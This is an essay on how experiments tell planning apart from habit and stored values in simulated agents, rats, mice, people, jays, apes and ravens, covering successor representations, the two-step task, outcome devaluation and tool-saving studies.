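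A different change separates the planner from the successor agent. The experimenter puts the 10 back in box B and then swaps the two pairs of boxes, so that C and D are behind the left junction and A and B are behind the right one. The experimenter then places each agent at the second junctions until it has learned what is there, but doesn't let it start from the first junction.

The planner combines this new knowledge with what it already knew about the first turn, works out that B is now on the right, and turns right. The successor agent has updated its predictions for the turns at the second junctions, but its prediction for the first turn changes only when it makes that turn. It still expects a left turn to lead to B, so it calculates a value of 10 for left and 5 for right and goes left, where the best reward is now 5.

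This result depends on what the agent stores predictions for. In their first simulations, Russek and colleagues stored predictions for each location and let the agent compare neighbouring locations before it moved. That one step of look-ahead would be enough to reveal the exchange in the four-box maze. Their mazes were larger, and an agent that had learned about a new barrier only from the square beside it still headed for the barrier from the starting square.

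### Comparing the rivals on several changes

The successor agent's predictions also depend on how it behaved while learning them. Suppose the boxes are back in their original places, and someone raises the payment in C from 4 to 20 and tells the agent. A planner turns right. The successor agent still expects to open D after turning right, because D used to be the better box on that side, so it compares 10 with 5 and goes left.

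If the agent had learned its predictions while turning at random, it would expect to open each of the two boxes on a given side half the time. It would value the right turn at (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 and the left turn at 5, so it would go right.

The agent might instead be using stored sequences. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews theories in which agents form chains of actions that reliably follow each other. In the maze, an agent might store "left, then right" as a unit that ends at B, and choose among four such units by their current rewards. Some definitions would count this as planning, since the agent resembles the commuter who recalls three ways of getting home and evaluates them. But the agent doesn't work out where a chain leads, so it won't notice the exchange until it has run the chain again.

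The following table gives each agent's first turn after each change. All of them went left before it.

| Agent | B emptied | Pairs exchanged | C raised to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Right | Right | Right |
| Successor agent, predictions from its best choices | Right | Left | Left |
| Successor agent, predictions from random turns | Right | Left | Right |
| Chooser among stored chains | Right | Left | Right |
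| One step of look-ahead, then cached values | Left | Right | Left |
| Cached values alone | Left | Left | Left |
| Cached values with enough replay | Right | Right | Right |

A test rules out only the alternatives it was designed to distinguish from planning. Emptying box B rules out an agent that uses only cached values, but it doesn't rule out either successor agent. The exchange test rules out both successor agents, but not the agent that looks one step ahead, because that agent learned new values for the second junctions when the experimenter placed it there. The same agent fails when box B is emptied, so an agent can pass the exchange test and still fail a seemingly easier one.

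An agent with cached values and enough replay passes all three tests, because it plans in the background between the change and its next choice. Russek and colleagues found that replay could make a stored table behave like a planner, allowing 10,000 replayed steps in one simulation. With too little replay, an agent with ordinary cached values failed every test, but one that used replay to update a successor representation still passed when only the reward had changed. An experimenter could therefore shorten the rest period, or fill it with a distracting task, and see whether performance falls. Time pressure during the choice should affect a tree search more than a lookup of stored values, which is quick.

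Some alternative explanations are specific to particular experiments. In the two-step task, a laboratory game in which a first choice leads to one of two further choices, a participant who infers a hidden state of the game may appear to be planning. In tests of preparing for the future, an animal may be attracted to an object because it previously received the object along with food, an effect called conditioned reinforcement.

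An experiment with people shows how hard it is to rule out every alternative explanation. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), 520 people learned routes through virtual rooms. They then started partway along the routes and learned about a change, and finally chose again from the beginning. The baseline group was 130 low-risk drinkers in a setting unrelated to alcohol. They often switched to the new best route when the rewards had changed, but when the connections between rooms had changed, they switched no more often than in a control condition where the best route stayed the same.

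A successor representation predicts that difference. But the participants also adapted to a large reward in a place they had had little reason to visit, like the 20 in box C. An agent with predictions based on its own best choices should have failed there. Musial and colleagues found that predictions based on random choices fitted better, although they considered this explanation only after seeing the results. A planner that learns about connections more slowly than about rewards fitted somewhat less well, but the researchers concluded that their data could not clearly separate the two explanations. In the four-box maze, an agent choosing among stored chains would also produce the same pattern.

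### What competence implies about world models

Behaviour can still reveal much about what an agent knows. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could act intelligently by responding to it directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits this idea by proving that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can recover a predictive model of its environment from its choices alone.

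The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full current state and has at least two actions. The probabilities of what follows each action don't change over time. The agent receives a goal and always makes the same choice for a given goal and history.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its maximum failure rate. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

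|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, for an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.75 at a depth of 2. That is useless, because a blind guess of one half could never be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound is about 0.11 at a depth of 50 and about 0.03 at a depth of 500.

The method is to have the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and an outsider who doesn't know this offers the agent a red button and a blue button. If the agent presses red, it succeeds if the door then opens at most k times in ten attempts. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent presses the button with the better chance of success, which is blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 upwards. From the switch at 7, the outsider can estimate the door's chance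 of opening as 7/10 after seeing only the button presses.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

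Cifuentes has since removed two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to the agent with cached values in the four-box maze, which has learned to pursue only one goal.

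Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. Suppose someone ran a planner on every goal and every history up to some length, and stored its choices in a table. The outsider could query the table in the same way and recover the same model, although looking up a choice involves no prediction. A network that copied the planner accurately enough would also meet the theorem's conditions.

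It would be difficult to put such questions to a rat, but an experimenter could try a simpler version by teaching it a signal for each of the four boxes and seeing whether it goes to the box signalled. If it does so reliably, it must have stored information about which turns lead to which box. It might have done this by learning four separate routes.

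## Changing the goal or the environment after learning

A rat that has learned four separate routes can appear to plan until it faces a situation those routes don't cover. Experimenters therefore let an animal learn about a place or a reward, change one thing, and watch what the animal does before it has time to relearn. The results of the earliest tests had several other possible explanations, some of which later designs have ruled out.

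### Learning a maze without a reward

The American psychologist Edward Tolman made such changes in mazes from about 1930. According to *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, Tolman thought goal-directed animals choose actions by consulting an internal model of their environment and do not rely only on which past actions were rewarded.

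In an experiment by Tolman and Charles Honzik, rats ran through a maze with many junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food, and a third found none until the eleventh day. By the next day, the third group made about as few wrong turns as the first. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the maze without showing it until they had a reason to.

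An agent with cached values would struggle to match the rats. Its values would all stay at 0 while the maze had no food, and after one run that ended in food, only the last turn would gain value. But a successor agent could match the rats if it had learned which turns lead where while exploring, and so could an agent with cached values if it had replayed its run overnight.

Detours are harder for a successor agent. In another maze, Tolman and Honzik gave rats a short, a medium and a long path to food, with the short and medium paths sharing a final stretch. The rats learned to take the medium path when a block near the start closed the short one. The experimenters then blocked the shared stretch. Many rats ran into the block, went back and took the long path without trying the medium one. A successor agent would probably have tried the medium path, because its stored predictions for that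 path would still have included reaching the food.

To test for shortcuts, an experimenter opens a path that the animal has never used. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to take a roundabout route to food, then blocked that route and opened new paths in many directions. The most popular path pointed roughly towards the food, but the rats may have been heading for a lamp near it. Even without a lamp, a rat that had kept track of the food's direction could have picked that path without knowing where it led.

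Each of these experiments also produces very little data per animal, because once a rat has gone round a block, it has direct experience of the detour and can repeat it from memory.

### Making a reward worthless

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter changes how much the animal wants the reward and leaves the apparatus alone. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. A hungry rat learns to press the left lever for pellets of one flavour and the right lever for another. Then, away from the levers, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats one flavour. (Letting it eat that flavour until it wants no more also works.) The rat then returns to the levers, which no longer deliver anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.

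Suppose the left lever's pellets are the ones that made the rat ill. A rat that chooses by predicting what each lever delivers will now prefer the right lever. A rat with cached values has only a number for each lever, with no record of which pellets the lever delivers, so it will press both about equally. The second lever acts as a control because illness or disappointment might make the rat less active in general, which would reduce its pressing of both levers.

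The final phase has to be free of rewards because a caching rat could otherwise learn from them. If the left lever still delivered pellets that the rat no longer wanted, its cached value would fall with each press, and the rat would soon prefer the right lever without having predicted anything. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reports that even heavily trained animals soon stop an action that keeps delivering a devalued food. When neither lever delivers anything, presses on both are equally unrewarded, so a preference for the right lever must come from what the rat already knew. The test has to be short because the rat gradually stops pressing altogether.

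A rat that passes this test remembers which food each lever produces and uses the food's current value to choose between them. This is weaker evidence of planning than choosing a sequence of actions would be, because the rat only has to link one action to one outcome. A successor agent would also pass, just as it turned right when someone emptied box B.

### What failing the devaluation test means

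Rats usually pass this kind of test after moderate training but may fail it after extensive training. Researchers have generally concluded that control shifts from a goal-directed system to a habitual one, and they have often identified the habitual system with cached values.

Balleine and Dezfouli criticize how researchers reach that conclusion. They call an action goal-directed if it is sensitive both to the value of its outcome and to whether the action still causes that outcome. To test the second condition, an experimenter can deliver the food whether or not the rat presses, and see whether the rat stops pressing. Many papers then define a habit as an action that fails these tests. But a failure means only that the experimenter found no difference between the test animals and a control group, which can happen for many reasons, such as the groups being too small.

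The animal might also have a faulty goal-directed system. It may have forgotten which lever produces which food, or be confused, or remember both the lever's outcome and its dislike of that food without connecting the two. Balleine and Dezfouli think this matters especially in people with psychiatric conditions, addictions or brain damage, whose behaviour may be neither properly goal-directed nor entirely habitual. Conditioned reflexes, in which an animal reacts to a signal for food, are another complication, because they too persist when the action makes no difference to the outcome.

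We need a definition of habit based on the features habits have, not just the ones they lack. Speed is a possible sign of habit, since practised actions start sooner and run faster. A fast action could finish before a slower goal-directed system can intervene, which would explain why people sometimes complete a familiar action they no longer want to perform.

Miller and colleagues doubt that habits involve cached values. They propose that an animal forms a habit by repeating an action in the same situation, whatever the result. In one of their simulations, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, B is rewarded half the time and A never is. The goal-directed part of the simulated agent soon learns that B is better, but the habitual part keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. Repeating an action strengthens the habit even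 when the goal-directed part chose it, so planned choices can become habits. Under this proposal, an animal that fails a devaluation test need not have stored any values, and model-free learning is closer to goal-directed choice than to habit.

An observer therefore learns more when an animal passes than when it fails. The safest conclusion from a failure is that the animal didn't use the outcome's current value in that test.

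### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment gives one brief test per change. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced what became known as the two-step task, in which the values change a little on every trial, so nearly every choice is a small test. Kuperwajs and colleagues call it perhaps the most influential experiment on sequences of choices in people.

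In the original version, 17 adults completed 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial they first chose between two symbols, A and B, which led to one of two second-stage states, X or Y. A led to Y 70% of the time and to X 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Each state offered a choice between two more options, and each of the four options had its own chance of paying out money.

The 70% and 30% probabilities never changed. The chances of a payout drifted slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, which gave participants a reason to keep learning. They knew that each first-stage symbol led mainly to one state, but had to learn which one. They had two seconds for each choice.

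The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant values both X and Y at 0.4, where the value of a state is the estimated chance of a payout from its better option. They choose A, which usually leads to Y, but this time it leads to X, and the option they pick there pays out. The participant raises their estimate for X to 0.8. On the next trial, someone who uses a model of the transitions calculates:

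- Value of A = (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.52
- Value of B = (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.68

A model-based chooser switches to B, because B is more likely to lead back to X. A model-free chooser chooses A again, because receiving money after choosing A raised A's stored value. The rarity of the transition and the identity of the second state don't affect the model-free chooser's decision.

The same reasoning gives four predictions about the next first-stage choice. These are tendencies, because even a participant with a clear preference sometimes picks the other symbol.

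| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, payout | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no payout | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, payout | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no payout | Switch | Repeat |

Researchers measure how often participants repeat their choice in each of the four cases. They take it as a sign of model-free learning if a payout makes repetition more likely regardless of the transition, and as a sign of model-based choice if the payout's effect reverses after a rare transition. Statisticians call this reversal an interaction between reward and transition.

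The model-free column shows predictions for an agent that credits its first choice directly with the money. Under the learning rule from the four-box maze, the payout would immediately raise the value of the option in X, but the value of A would not rise until a later visit. Daw and colleagues allowed for both kinds of learning with a parameter that runs from 0 (the maze rule) to 1 (full direct credit). Its median across participants was 0.57.

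The results showed both signatures. A payout made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, and the effect depended on the transition. When the researchers fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value, the median weight was 39% for model-based values and 61% for model-free ones. The model combines both values on every trial, so the 39% is not the share of trials on which people planned. In the example, if the stored values were 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, the combined values would be about 0.69 for A and 0.51 for B, so this participant would probably repeat A despite knowing how the transitions work.

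The reward effect was clear in 14 of the 17 participants, the interaction in 10, and both in 7. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, also reflected both model-free and model-based values. It reflected model-based values more strongly in people whose choices did the same.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues simulated agents that never look ahead and found several ways they could produce the model-based pattern. Some of these depend on changes researchers have made to the task. In the original version, planning brings little benefit. A model-based agent with the best possible settings earned a reward on 55.7% of simulated trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Animals are unlikely to make an effort for such a small gain, so researchers who adapt the task for them tend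 to increase the difference between the good and bad options.

Akam and colleagues studied one such version. The common transition happens 80% of the time, and the agent makes no choice at the second stage. One second-stage state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Planning now helps, since the model-based agent is rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But the model-free agent also shows the interaction that is supposed to identify planning.

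The cause is what the agent believed before the trial. Suppose X is currently the better state, so B is the correct first choice. After choosing B, an agent has a 16% chance of a rare transition without a payout (0.2 × 0.8). After choosing A, the chance is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The agent has therefore chosen correctly on most trials with a rare transition and no payout. It usually chose B because B already had a clearly higher stored value, and one missed payout may not lower that value enough to change the next choice. The agent then repeats B, as a planner would, without having used the transition. Researchers can correct for this by including in their analysis whether the previous choice was correct. In the original task the effect is too small to matter. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that fairly small design changes can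 make purely model-free agents show the interaction.

A second problem survives this correction. An agent could treat the place where it last received a payout as a signal for what to do next, using four fixed rules:

- After a payout in X, choose B.
- After a payout in Y, choose A.
- After no payout in X, choose A.
- After no payout in Y, choose B.

These rules reproduce the whole model-based column of the table. For example, after a rare transition from A to X and a payout, an agent following the first rule chooses B. The agent can learn the rules by trial and error, and doesn't have to change them when X and Y exchange roles. But it considers only the previous trial, while a model-based agent is also influenced by earlier ones, so an experimenter can detect it by checking whether earlier trials affect its choices.

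A more sophisticated agent avoids even that mistake. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, "X is good" or "Y is good", and uses all its recent payouts to work out which is more likely. If it starts undecided and gets a payout in X, the probability that X is good rises to 80%. A second payout in X raises it to about 94%. The full calculation also allows for a small chance that the states have just exchanged roles. The agent follows a fixed habit for each condition, choosing B when X is good and A when Y is good. It earned about as much as the model-based agent, and its choices looked very similar.

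This agent has some knowledge of how the task works, but it doesn't predict what its actions will lead to. Akam and colleagues could tell it apart from a planner by fitting models of both to its choices, using 10 sessions of 10,000 simulated trials each. Real experiments produce far less data, and real animals may mix several strategies.

An agent needs to see many exchanges between X and Y to learn such habits. The objection is therefore weaker for most experiments on people, who do only about 200 trials and receive an explanation of the task first. It is much stronger for experiments on animals, which usually need long training. To make the habits harder to learn, Akam and colleagues suggest sometimes reversing which first choice leads to which state. The habit "after a payout in X, choose B" would then be wrong half the time, but an agent that keeps its model of the transitions up to date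 could adapt.

### Planning that looks like habit

A test can also miss planning that is present. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that people who plan with a wrong idea of the task can appear partly model-free.

The two researchers had set out to study habits, but found that payouts sometimes had a negative effect on repetition that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task, as they recall in a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* To see what misunderstandings could do, they simulated agents that always planned but had false beliefs. These simulations appear in a conference poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*

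One simulated agent treated a particular first-stage symbol as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Another used a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones, as a person might who thought rare transitions were flukes. Suppose this second agent values both X and Y at 0.4 and chooses A. If A leads to Y, as it usually does, and there is a payout, the value of Y rises to 0.88, and A becomes better than B by about 0.19. If A leads to X instead, a payout raises the value of X only to 0.52, and B becomes better than A by about 0.05.

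With equal learning rates, these two effects would be equally strong and would cancel out on average. Here the effect favouring a repeat of A is four times as strong as the one favouring a switch. A payout therefore makes repetition more likely overall, which the standard analysis counts as model-free learning. When Feher da Silva and Hare fitted the usual mixed model to both agents' choices, the results wrongly indicated that each agent combined planning with model-free learning.

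They then gave 45 people one of two versions of the task, each with a story that explained the rare transitions. One story was about a magic carpet and the other about a spaceship. The median weight on model-based values was 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with the spaceship story, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people.

However, another group repeated the magic-carpet version, which has better instructions, with 59 people and still found a mixture of model-based and model-free signatures. The mixture remained after they excluded participants who had misunderstood the task, so some model-free influence on people's choices may be real. But a low model-based weight is poor evidence that a person didn't plan unless the experimenter has checked what that person believed about the task.

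### Networks that show the signature

A neural network can produce the model-based pattern after purely model-free training. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries information in its activity from one step to the next. At each step, the network received the current state, its previous action and the resulting reward.

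Their version of the two-step task had transition probabilities of 75% and 25%. One second-stage state paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the researchers picked the better state at random for each short episode. After training, they froze the network's weights, so it could adapt to a new episode only through changes in its activity. It still adapted, and its choices showed what they call a "perfectly model-based profile". Without reward information, it performed at chance.

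The training algorithm had therefore produced a second, different way of learning inside the network. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the brain's dopamine system similarly trains the prefrontal cortex, gradually, to learn by itself.

The network's choices are weak evidence that it planned, and Wang and colleagues point to the alternative explanations that Akam and colleagues raised. The task particularly suits an agent that infers a hidden condition, because the transitions were the same in every episode and only the better state varied. After a single payout, such an agent would be 90% confident about which state was better, and it would then need only one fixed response for each possibility.

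Researchers have also given the task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented it to GPT-3, an early large language model, as written prompts. GPT-3's choices followed the model-based pattern, which the paper interpreted as a deliberate model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, uses the task to score each model for "model-basedness". The score depends on how a model's choices respond to the previous trial, so the four fixed rules would also score highly. A language model may also have read about the task and its expected answers during training, in which case it could reproduce those answers without inferring a hidden state.

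### A new goal on every run

Thomas Akam later helped design an experiment that makes fixed habits much less useful. For *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) built a raised maze about a metre across from a six-by-six grid of small towers. Removable walkways connect neighbouring towers, so the experimenters can change the layout. Each tower has a light and a port that can deliver water.

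On each trial, one randomly chosen tower lights up, and a thirsty mouse gets water if it goes there and pokes its nose into the port. Another tower then lights up, and the mouse starts from where it is. There are 1,260 possible pairs of start and goal. A single habit for each tower, such as "turn left here", would not work because the correct turn depends on the goal.

The mouse might still just head for the light. To distinguish this from knowing the routes, the experimenters needed places where the shortest route starts by leading away from the goal. Suppose the goal is two towers east and one north of the mouse. The walkway east leads to a dead end, while the walkway south starts a five-step route to the goal. A step east would bring the mouse closer to the goal in a straight line but leave it six steps away along the walkways. A step south would take it further away in a straight line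 but leave only four steps.

Pereira and colleagues generated 170,000 random layouts and calculated how often the two strategies would disagree in each. The layouts with the most disagreement were mostly one long corridor folded into the grid, where a mouse has little to decide except which direction to go. So the researchers also looked for layouts that spread the shortest routes more evenly over the towers. They chose Maze A for the most disagreement and Maze B as a compromise between disagreement and evenly spread routes.

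Eight mice navigated four layouts in turn: a grid with every walkway in place, a maze the researchers had designed by hand, Maze A and Maze B. Another eight took part in a pilot. The dataset contains 59,651 journeys and 282,855 choice points. The researchers scored only a mouse's first visit to each tower on each journey, to avoid counting cases where it had just corrected a mistake.

Where the two strategies disagreed, the mice mostly took the shortest route. In the hand-designed maze they were slightly better than chance on the first day, but improved sharply on the second. In Mazes A and B they were well above chance on the first day.

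The researchers also fitted a model that predicts each step from a mixture of influences. Leaving out the effects of experience, the preference for an action a is

preference(a) = β₁ [d(l, g) − d(lₐ, g)] + β₂ [D(l, g) − D(lₐ, g)] + β₃ u(a)

Here l is the mouse's location, lₐ is where the action would take it, g is the goal, d is the straight-line distance, and D is the length of the shortest route. The last term, u(a), is 0 for a U-turn and 1 for any other action, and is included because mice rarely turn back. In the example, going south changes D from 5 to 4, which adds β₂ to the preference, while going east changes it from 5 to 6, which subtracts β₂. Both fitted weights were above zero, but the weight for route length was much larger than the weight for straight-line distance. Route length also became more influential as the mice got to know a maze.

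This is good evidence that the mice knew how the towers were connected and could use that knowledge to reach whichever goal lit up, but it doesn't show how they used it. An agent could in principle learn a separate set of cached values for each of the 36 goals. Pereira and colleagues think this is unlikely, because nothing such an agent learned on the way to one goal would help it reach another, and the mice learned new mazes quickly.

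The successor representation is a more serious alternative explanation, because a new goal changes where the reward is but not how the towers connect. A successor agent that has explored the maze widely predicts more visits to nearby towers than to towers many steps away. If it moves to whichever neighbouring tower makes a visit to the goal most likely, it will tend to follow short routes without simulating any of them. The mice's quick start in a new maze doesn't rule this out, because the first day's score comes from a session of about 45 minutes, during which a successor agent could also have learned. Pereira and colleagues list stored long-range relationships of this kind among the possible mechanisms, along with step-by-step simulation of future actions and networks whose activity settles on a route.

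They suggest adding or removing a single walkway in each session, which would turn the maze into a series of shortcut and detour problems. The most useful journeys would come just after a mouse first finds a walkway missing. A planner could immediately avoid other routes that depend on that walkway, even when starting from a distant tower. A successor agent would keep choosing some of these routes until it had travelled them again.

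## Testing whether animals prepare for a later need

A thirsty mouse that runs to a lit tower for water already wants the water. Psychologists who compare species often set a harder test, in which the animal must act now for a need it doesn't feel yet, as a person does when buying breakfast after a large dinner. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that only humans can do this, because other animals' present needs govern what they do. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, describe this ability as projecting oneself into a future state with different needs or desires.

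A related standard is the spoon test, which the memory researcher Endel Tulving took from an Estonian story. A girl dreams of a party where everyone is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. In the animal version, the subject picks an object that it can use only later, often in another place.

The two standards are easy to confuse. A hungry ape that saves a tool for an hour and then uses it to get fruit passes a version of the spoon test, but it may have wanted the fruit the whole time. It would meet the Bischof-Köhler standard only if it had saved the tool when it didn't want fruit.

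The working definition of planning includes neither standard. The person with two errands was planning, whether or not they were hungry when they bought the food. Musgrave and colleagues also cite the view that imagining a different feeling and simulating a future action are separate abilities. An animal could therefore fail the stricter test and still plan a route.

### Jays storing breakfast

Western scrub-jays hide food and collect it later. In 2007, Raby and colleagues let jays learn what they would find in different compartments in the morning, then gave them food to store. The jays stored food where they could expect to have none at breakfast. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) also describes a version with two foods, in which the jays stored more of one food in the compartment that would otherwise offer only the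 other.

These results do not show whether the birds were already hungry when they stored the food. Later experiments addressed this by relying on the fact that a bird temporarily prefers other foods after eating its fill of one. According to van Schaik and colleagues, scrub-jays and Eurasian jays stored the food they would want when they could collect it, even when they preferred a different food while storing. These experiments challenge the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly than the others described here.

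The main objection is that jays specialize in hiding food. A bird with an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food over many places would also store a food where it was missing, without thinking about breakfast. That tendency alone wouldn't explain why the birds stored a food they didn't currently want, but they could have evolved to do that too. Researchers therefore looked for tasks that animals don't face in nature.

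### Apes and ravens saving tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained bonobos and orangutans (five of each, according to Scientific American) to use a tool to get a treat from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape went to a waiting room, and someone removed the tools it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could return and get the treat if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

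The apes did this more often than expected by chance, including in a test with a 14-hour delay. They also succeeded when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing. But the procedure didn't make them want something different later from what they wanted at the start.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested five captive ravens on two tasks. In one, a raven dropped a stone into a box to release food. In the other, it handed a bottle cap to a person in exchange for food. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. The birds first learned that the stone and the cap could earn food, and handled other objects that never did. Later they chose from a tray of objects, then had to wait for the box or the person to appear.

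| Test | Stone chosen | Cap chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute wait, small treat on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| No wait, small treat on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The tray held one useful object and three useless ones, so a bird choosing at random would have been right a quarter of the time, or a fifth of the time when the tray also held a treat. The bird sometimes also had to keep the object it chose and use it. In the first test, the ravens exchanged about 78% of the caps they had taken.

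Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize two results. Every raven chose the useful object on the first trial of each task, before it could have learned from the test itself. The ravens also turned down the small treat more often when they could use the object at once than when they had to wait. They argue that the wait should have made no difference if the object had only a fixed value of its own.

### How a tool can become valuable in itself

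Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with an agent that never imagines the future and relies instead on conditioned reinforcement. For example, a rabbit that has often heard a click just before food will learn new behaviours that produce only the click, because the click has become rewarding.

Lind's agent stores two kinds of number. One, v, is the value of performing a particular action towards a particular object. The other, w, is the value of encountering the object at all. Each time an action leads from one thing to the next, the agent updates both:

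Δv = α (u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set to 0.2. Food has an inborn value of 6, and every v starts at 1. To follow a raven learning about the stone, we leave out the small penalty Lind gives each action and start each w at 0.

On the first run, the raven takes the stone, comes to the box, drops the stone in and gets food. The box's learned value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8, because the box was still worth nothing when the raven reached it. On the second run, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the value of taking it rises to 0.88. After eight runs, about the minimum the real ravens had, that value is about 3.1. Five unrewarded tries with a useless object lower the value of taking that object from 1 to about 0.33.

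The agent usually chooses the action with the highest v, but sometimes explores. With Lind's settings, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^v. On its first test, our raven chooses the stone over three useless objects about 85% of the time. The real birds had at least 35 training exchanges with the bottle cap. After that many exchanges, the value of taking the cap would rise almost to 6, and the agent would take it about 99% of the time.

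The waiting period makes little difference to this agent, because stored values last. A raven that learned to value a cap yesterday still values it today, and it can value the cap more than a small treat with a value of 2. The agent is only choosing the most valuable thing on the tray, although its choice looks like foresight and self-control.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, and they reproduced most of the main patterns, including ravens outperforming apes. The simulation failed when Lind removed the second equation, which lets the agent learn a value for what comes next. Taking a tool never brings food immediately, so without that value the agent did not learn to take one and increasingly chose the small treat. An experimenter who had ruled out only the simpler kind of learning, which lacks this value, might wrongly conclude that the animals planned.

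The simulation matched the real birds less closely in some places. The ravens took the small treat on about a quarter of the trials with a wait, while the simulated birds in the bottle-cap task almost never did. Lind's agent does choose better in the test without a wait, because correct choices then earn food more regularly. That test also came last, so the birds had more practice by then. Kabadayi and Osvath used this result to argue against a fixed value, but it doesn't rule out a value that changes with experience.

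Mulcahy and Call included a control against simple learning, in which apes that brought the tool back got a treat without having to use the tool. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of the four apes never brought it and the other two seldom did. This suggests that the apes in the main tests weren't carrying the tool just because they had been rewarded for it. Lind's simulation fitted the control results worst, since its simulated apes brought the tool more often than the real ones did. Lind replies that the link between tool and treat was harder to learn in the control, so the apes' failure is difficult to interpret.

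The simulation shows that ravens and apes could have passed these tests without representing a future event, but it doesn't show that they did.

### What each side would accept

Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, concluded that the raven experiment does not demonstrate planning. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf had already argued that there might be simpler explanations, chiefly that a raven might pick the stone because it is the best object on the tray now, without thinking about its later use.

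*Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, a reply by Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. This definition doesn't require the animal to simulate anything or to have a different need later. Lind points out that an agent with conditioned reinforcement meets it. So the two sides could agree on everything the ravens did and still disagree about whether the birds planned.

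Kabadayi and Osvath regard success on first trials and in tasks unrelated to an animal's natural behaviour as key evidence. The critics think those results are not enough if only one object on the tray has ever been useful. They want the animal to choose among several objects that have been useful, with the right choice depending on which problem is coming. An experiment by Dickerson, Ainge and Seed shows why this matters. Children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at chance, although they could remember the problem.

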